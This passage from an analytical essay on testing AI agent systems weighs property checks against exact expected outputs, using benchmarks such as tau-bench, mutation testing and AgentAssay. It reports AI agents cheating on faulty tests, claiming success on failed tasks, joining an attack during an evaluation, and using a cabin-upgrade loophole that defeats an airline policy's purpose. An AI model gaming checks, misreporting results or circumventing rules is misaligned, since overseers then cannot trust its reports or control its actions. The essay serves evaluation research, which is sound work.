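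The choice of tools matters for the same reason. Agents in Emergence World could punch one another because the designers gave them a tool for it, which few companies will do. Vaid's experiments are closer to real work, since deployed coding agents read one another's code and run tests. But the 94% figure applies to problems with a faulty test and a visible cheat, so a company would need to know how often its own agents meet such problems before it could estimate anything from that figure.

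Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. This is sensible for common failures, but if a failure never appeared, the result is zero whatever the factor. It would be better to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After 100 clean runs, that bound is 3%, and a factor of five would raise it to 15%. The size of the factor remains a guess until somebody compares a simulation with the system it represents.

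They also recommend testing in stages, from simple simulations through a realistic but isolated copy to a small pilot and then full use with monitoring. Results from each stage can correct estimates from the one before. If agents break a rule three times as often in the pilot as they did in the simulation, the tester has a first measured value for the safety factor. However, the extra human supervision in a pilot may hide problems that appear later.

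Some evidence of group misbehaviour comes from outside artificial towns. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a model evaluation, came into contact through a shared store of software packages. Most of the agents active there joined an attack. The evaluators had deliberately relaxed some safeguards, so the incident can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use. But nobody had designed the package store for contact between agents, and a scenario that listed only the official channels would have omitted it.

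## Whether properties can replace expected outputs

The case for judging agents by properties is an argument in four steps:

1. A system of AI agents has many acceptable runs.
2. A fixed expected output rejects some of those runs.
3. Properties can accept the acceptable runs and reject the others.
4. So properties should be the success criterion.

The market fits the first two premises, since run B was acceptable and the exact-balance test rejected it. Premise 3 describes an oracle that is both sound and complete, which real oracles generally are not. But step 4 would also follow from the weaker premise that checking properties leads to fewer mistakes than checking expected outputs.

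An expected output is a property in the formal sense, so the dispute is about how narrow the set of acceptable traces should be. Testing against an expected output rejects any behavior the tester did not foresee, good or bad, while testing against a list of rules accepts any behavior that breaks none of them.

### Many conversations, one final database

Some tasks allow many paths but have only one correct result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) builds its customer-service benchmark from such tasks. In one, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts.

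The agent can ask its questions in any order and look up anything. It passes if the final database is identical to a target in which the only change is the return of the bottle, and if its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The score is the product of these two checks, each worth 0 or 1.

Making sure that each task had only one correct result took a lot of work. If the instructions leave the payment method open, the simulated customer may name a different one in each run, and the final databases will differ. Yao and colleagues therefore kept rewriting the instructions until they found no more ambiguities. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times and inspected those that agents rarely or never solved.

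So premise 2 can fail, but only because the tester has fixed what the customer wants. A tester could do the same to the market by telling the buyer which items to buy and at what price, and deciding in advance which ones arrive faulty. The final balances would then be predictable, but the test would no longer cover haggling.

Final-state comparison was still widely used in late 2026. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values it for leaving no room for subjective judgement. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) accepts any action that produces the target database and counts every missing, extra or incorrect change as a failure. LOCA-Bench, one of the benchmarks in *When Agents Fail* (2026), also gives one point for an exact match and none otherwise. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, added telecom tasks in which the customer has tools too. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), agents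 scored 18 to 25 points lower when guiding a customer than when acting alone.

Models have become much better at these tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks and 35% of its airline tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected 9,876 runs by eight later models from the public τ²-bench leaderboard, 82% of which passed. In 36% of the failures, the agent presented the failed task as a success, which is a good reason to check the database instead of the agent's closing message.

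Scores on the airline tasks are now a poor guide to which model is best. OpenRouter runs the tasks to compare the providers that serve a model, not the models themselves, according to its *τ²-Bench* page. *tau2 bench airline*, which appears to be a copy of that page, lists Claude Fable 5 first with 79.9% on 29 October 2026. The eight older models had averaged 78% on the airline tasks. The set-ups may differ, but when much stronger models barely improve on a score, some of the targets may be wrong. Such errors are common in new tasks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that a manual review of all 580 of its tasks before release found 101 that needed correction.

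### Bad runs that reach the right state

A bad run can also match a correct target. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database in the right state.

In other tasks, the agent should leave the database unchanged. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, for example, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such an agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* therefore wrongly assumes that every run with a passing score completed its task correctly.

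*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) acknowledges that a check on the final state ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation, but uses it anyway for simplicity and comparability. *SOPBench* (2025) checks the final database and also uses a graph of required actions to test whether the agent made the necessary verifications. This combines an expected output with a property of the trace, and each covers something the other misses.

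### The cabin-upgrade loophole

Agents can follow every written rule and still defeat its purpose. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it lets customers change cabin class and allows flight changes on other tickets. In a section on "policy loophole discovery" in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that the model found it could upgrade a customer from basic economy and then change the flight.

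The rule that the model followed concerns only the ticket's class at the moment of the change:

always (flight change → the ticket is not basic economy)

The airline presumably meant a rule about the ticket's history:

always (flight change → the ticket has never been basic economy)

The upgrade satisfies the first rule and violates the second. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behaviour persisted across several versions of the model but disappeared when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent "any path to modification". A better property closed the loophole, but only after somebody had noticed it in a trace.

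The expected output was more robust in one respect. It was a refusal, so these runs failed even though nobody had thought of the upgrade trick when writing the target. But that also means nobody had considered whether the trick was acceptable. The customer would pay for the upgrade, and Anthropic's announcement attributes the failing score to an unanticipated way of helping. In Yao and colleagues' own opening example, the agent refuses a similar change and then proposes cancelling and rebooking, which also gets the customer a different flight.

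Claude broke no explicit instruction, unlike the coding agents that Vaid observed cheating on a faulty test. Whether it did anything wrong depends on why the airline has the rule. A tester has to ask the airline for that reason, because it isn't in the target database or the formula.

### Properties written by language models

Premise 3 also assumes that somebody can write good properties, which is difficult. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) say in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* that this is why programmers use property-based tests less than example-based tests.

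A property can be too weak to catch a wrong output. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose output must be in order. A program that loses some of the numbers still passes, so the tester also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

A property can also require behavior that the program was never meant to have. Maaz and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads Python software, infers properties from its documentation and code, tests them on random inputs and reports likely bugs. The agent assumed from the name and inheritance of an object called LookupDict that the object would behave like an ordinary Python dictionary. It does not, and its maintainer had already said that it was not meant to.

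The agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports, at about $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports drawn at random from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Their agreement before discussion was low (a kappa of 0.31), so even experienced programmers found it hard to say which properties the software should have had.

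Some of the bugs were serious. NumPy, a widely used library, sometimes returned negative samples from a statistical distribution that can never produce them. In another package, a function that should split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk over and over. The agent had tested whether the chunks could be put back together to form the original dictionary.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers. Its 2,352 finished tests produced 627 distinct failures. They examined 30 of these at random and judged 9 to be genuine. For a simpler tool that never runs its own tests, 4 of 30 were genuine, but the samples are too small to show which tool is better.

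Maaz and colleagues sampled reports that the agent had chosen to write and a model had ranked highly, while Naziri and colleagues sampled from all the failures of the finished tests. The programs also differed, so the fall from 56% to 30% doesn't mean that models got worse at writing properties. Both figures suggest that a person should look at a failed property before calling it a bug.

The results were much better after such a review. In a separate search for bugs, Naziri and colleagues used a model to filter the failures, read the remaining candidates themselves and reported 180 bugs. Developers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and 68 were still pending. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had also been reported independently by other people.

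Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or similar errors. The other 156 were wrong results, which a tester can detect only by knowing something about the correct results. One of these bugs was in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, the entry "\*/2" for the day of the week means every second day starting on Sunday, but cronie also listed a run on a Monday.

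Naziri and colleagues used a model to classify what the tests checked:

| What the test checks | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| A condition on one result, such as a limit or a calculated value | 54% |
| A metamorphic relation between two runs | 21% |
| Agreement with another implementation | 19% |
| That undoing an operation restores the original | 3.5% |
| Only that the program does not crash | 1.5% |

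The property came from the program's documentation in 78% of the tests. An agent's nearest equivalent to documentation is its policy or instructions, so properties taken from them would have the same gaps, such as the cabin-upgrade loophole. Most of the programs in these studies also give the same answer each time, which makes a failure easier to confirm than in a live market.

The rates of genuine bugs, 56% and 30%, describe only properties that failed. Nobody reviewed the properties that passed to see whether they were too weak. A weak property may do more harm, because when it passes, nobody has a reason to look. Tests can also become weaker as their author revises them. In one session, the agent found and reported a failure in PyTorch, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure.

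Some requirements can't be expressed as properties. He and colleagues tried to turn 243 claims from research papers into executable properties. They could write a faithful property and connect it to the reported evidence for only 54 claims (22%). Most of the others needed a different kind of verification.

### Progress requirements, exact values and controls

Testers can fix several of these weaknesses and still use properties. As in the simulated town with two crimes and no survivors, they need to pair a rule that only forbids things with one that requires progress. For the non-refundable ticket, they can pair "never refund it" with "tell the customer why".

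Where only one answer is right, the tester should keep an exact check. The market's final balances vary from run to run, but some values in a trace can be calculated exactly from others. In run C, the refunds should have come to 40 credits but came to 60. The tester could not have known the correct total before the run, but can calculate it from the trace. The cronie test likewise used a 92-line model of the manual to calculate the right times for each random schedule. Property-based testing can therefore still use expected outputs, but the tester calculates them for each run.

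Testers can also check the tests themselves. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) audited 639 tasks in which agents work at a command line. No agent had honestly passed 125 of them. Such a task may be hard, its reference solution may be broken, or its checking program may accept the wrong behaviour. The audit used three kinds of control run: the reference solution, which should pass; an empty solution, which should fail; and adversarial trials. The market's five ledger rules would fail the empty-solution control, because they all hold when the agents do nothing.

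Who writes the tests also matters. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build customer-service agents from a company's records and check them before submission. The coding agents wrote their own tests, which overlooked the same problems as their designs. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the final evaluation, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts. The tests were only one of several causes of the low score, since the coding agents also skimmed the records and asked the client almost nothing.

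### Planting faults in the market

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. The tester plants a fault in the program to create a "mutant", then runs the tests. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Suppose a tester plants seven faults in the market, one at a time, and checks the five ledger rules in the ordinary scenario without an outage.

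| Planted fault | Rule that fails |
|---|---|
| The ledger program gives the seller one credit too many | The credits add up to 1,000 |
| The refund agent pays again when the buyer repeats a complaint | At most one payment per item |
| The refund agent pays for an item that nobody ordered | No refund without an earlier order |
| The seller never answers offers below 15 credits | Every order closes within 20 steps |
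| The refund agent never pays | None |
| The refund agent repays only half the price | None |
| The refund agent also pays for sound items | None |

The rules catch four of the seven faults, a score of 57%. If the scenario includes an outage, the recovery rule also catches the refund agent that never pays, and the score rises to 71%. The score therefore depends on the scenarios as well as the properties.

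The two remaining faults go undetected because no rule connects the size of a refund to the price or condition of the item. The tester could add an exact check that, for every complaint made before step 400, the total refund by the end equals the price if the item was faulty and zero if it was sound. This check alone catches four of the seven faults, including the double payment, and together with the original rules it raises the score to 100%.

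A perfect score shows only that the tests catch these seven faults. The tester should also run the unchanged market, because a property that always fails would kill every mutant. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, such as a ledger program that checks the buyer's balance twice instead of once. The tester should leave these "equivalent" mutants out of the score.

This is harder with live agents because their behavior varies by chance from run to run. The double payment appears only if the buyer repeats a complaint. If that happens in one run out of five, there is about an 11% chance that the fault will not appear in any of ten runs.

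He and colleagues compared their properties with language-model judges by planting 553 faults in reported results and preparing 19 correct examples as controls. The properties caught all 553 faults and raised no false alarms. A model judge given the same evidence caught 342, and one with a calculator caught 319. This is strong evidence for explicit properties wherever somebody can write them, but it does not cover the 189 claims for which He and colleagues had no usable property.

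### AgentAssay's mutants and coverage measures

A fault in an agent may lie in its instructions or its model, not only in its code. Bhardwaj therefore gives AgentAssay, the testing software with three verdicts, twelve ways to create a mutant:

| What changes | Mutations |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a key word with a synonym; reorder the instructions; add irrelevant text; delete an instruction |
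| Tools | Remove a tool; reorder the list of tools; put misleading information in a tool's description |
| Model | Switch to a model of similar ability; switch to an older or weaker one |
| Context | Cut the input short; add irrelevant documents; reorder its parts |

Agents' behavior varies between runs even without a mutation, so Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed if, in some scenario, the verdict changes, the pass rate changes by a statistically significant and sufficiently large amount, or the outputs or traces show a significantly different pattern.

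Two of these conditions can make weak tests look good. One counts a changed verdict as a kill, but a verdict can change by chance. With 200 runs and a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes only slightly more than half the time, so two tests of the same, unchanged agent would disagree about half the time. The other condition counts a change in outputs or traces, which does not involve the tester's properties, so a suite whose only property is "true" could kill mutants whenever they behaved differently. A tester who wants to evaluate the properties should count only significant changes in how often they hold.

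Equivalent mutants are also hard to recognise. For example, a good agent should behave the same when a synonym replaces a word in its prompt. Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials shows no significant difference, and acknowledges that this can inflate the score. If the tester used the suite's own runs to judge equivalence, every mutant the suite missed would be excluded as equivalent, and the score would be 100% however weak the suite was.

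Bhardwaj proves that a suite with a high mutation score has at least a certain chance of detecting a real regression. The proof assumes that tests that detect simple faults also detect the complex faults that real changes cause. Bhardwaj notes that nobody has validated this at scale for agents. The paper reports no mutation scores, and its experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

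AgentAssay also measures coverage, meaning how much of an agent's possible behaviour the tests have exercised:

| Measure | How AgentAssay calculates it |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used ÷ tools available |
| Decision paths | Different sequences of actions and tools seen ÷ estimated number of possible sequences |
| States | 1 − e^(−*n*/λ), where *n* is the number of different simplified states seen and λ the number typical of such agents |
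| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tried ÷ all extreme values |
| Models | Models tested ÷ models that the agent should support |

The overall figure is the geometric mean of the five, so a zero on any measure makes the total zero.

When runs are long, the path measure doesn't help a tester decide how many are enough. It estimates the number of possible paths as *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *d* is the number of different paths seen, *f*₁ the number seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. If 300 runs of the market produced 300 different paths, *f*₂ would be zero and the estimate would be undefined. If two of those runs took the same path, the estimate would be 299 + 298²/2 = 44,701 paths, and coverage would be 0.7%.

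High coverage doesn't show that the tests checked anything. The refund agent could use every tool in every run while no property covered the size of its payments. Bhardwaj says the experiments confirm a link between coverage and fault detection, but they included no planted faults, so they could not have shown such a link.

Both methods also treat the agent as a single unit. None of the twelve mutations alters the ledger program, the order of turns or a message between two agents, and no coverage measure counts which agents have interacted. To test the market, a tester would have to add mutations such as losing a complaint or making a seller imitate its neighbours, and record whether each pair of agents has interacted under each disturbance.

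### Matching the check to the requirement

A weaker form of the argument holds. Properties should be the main success criterion where many different runs are acceptable, provided the tester has shown that the properties can fail. Exact checks are better where there is one right answer, and a person still has to judge some questions.

| Requirement | Example | Suitable check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
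| One correct final state | The customer's order shows one return and no other change | Exact comparison with a target | The target is wrong, or the agent reaches it by breaking a rule or doing nothing |
| A value that follows from the trace | Each refund equals the price of the faulty item | Exact value, calculated after the run | The log lacks a value that the calculation needs |
| A forbidden action | The refund agent never pays twice | Safety property, paired with a progress requirement | The agent avoids the violation by doing nothing |
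| An order of events or a deadline | Every order closes within 20 steps | Property of the trace | The deadline reflects a few early runs instead of a real need |
| A rate or tendency | The buyer's private spending limit does not affect prices | Property of many runs | Too few runs |
| The condition of the group | At least 90 of 100 agents can still afford an item | Population property | One agent accounts for most of the result |
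| The meaning of a message | The refund agent does not mislead the buyer | Human judgement, or a model judge that people have checked | The judge's false alarms outnumber rare failures |
| The purpose of a rule | An upgrade does not serve as a way around a ban on flight changes | Human judgement, then a new property | Nobody reads the runs that passed |
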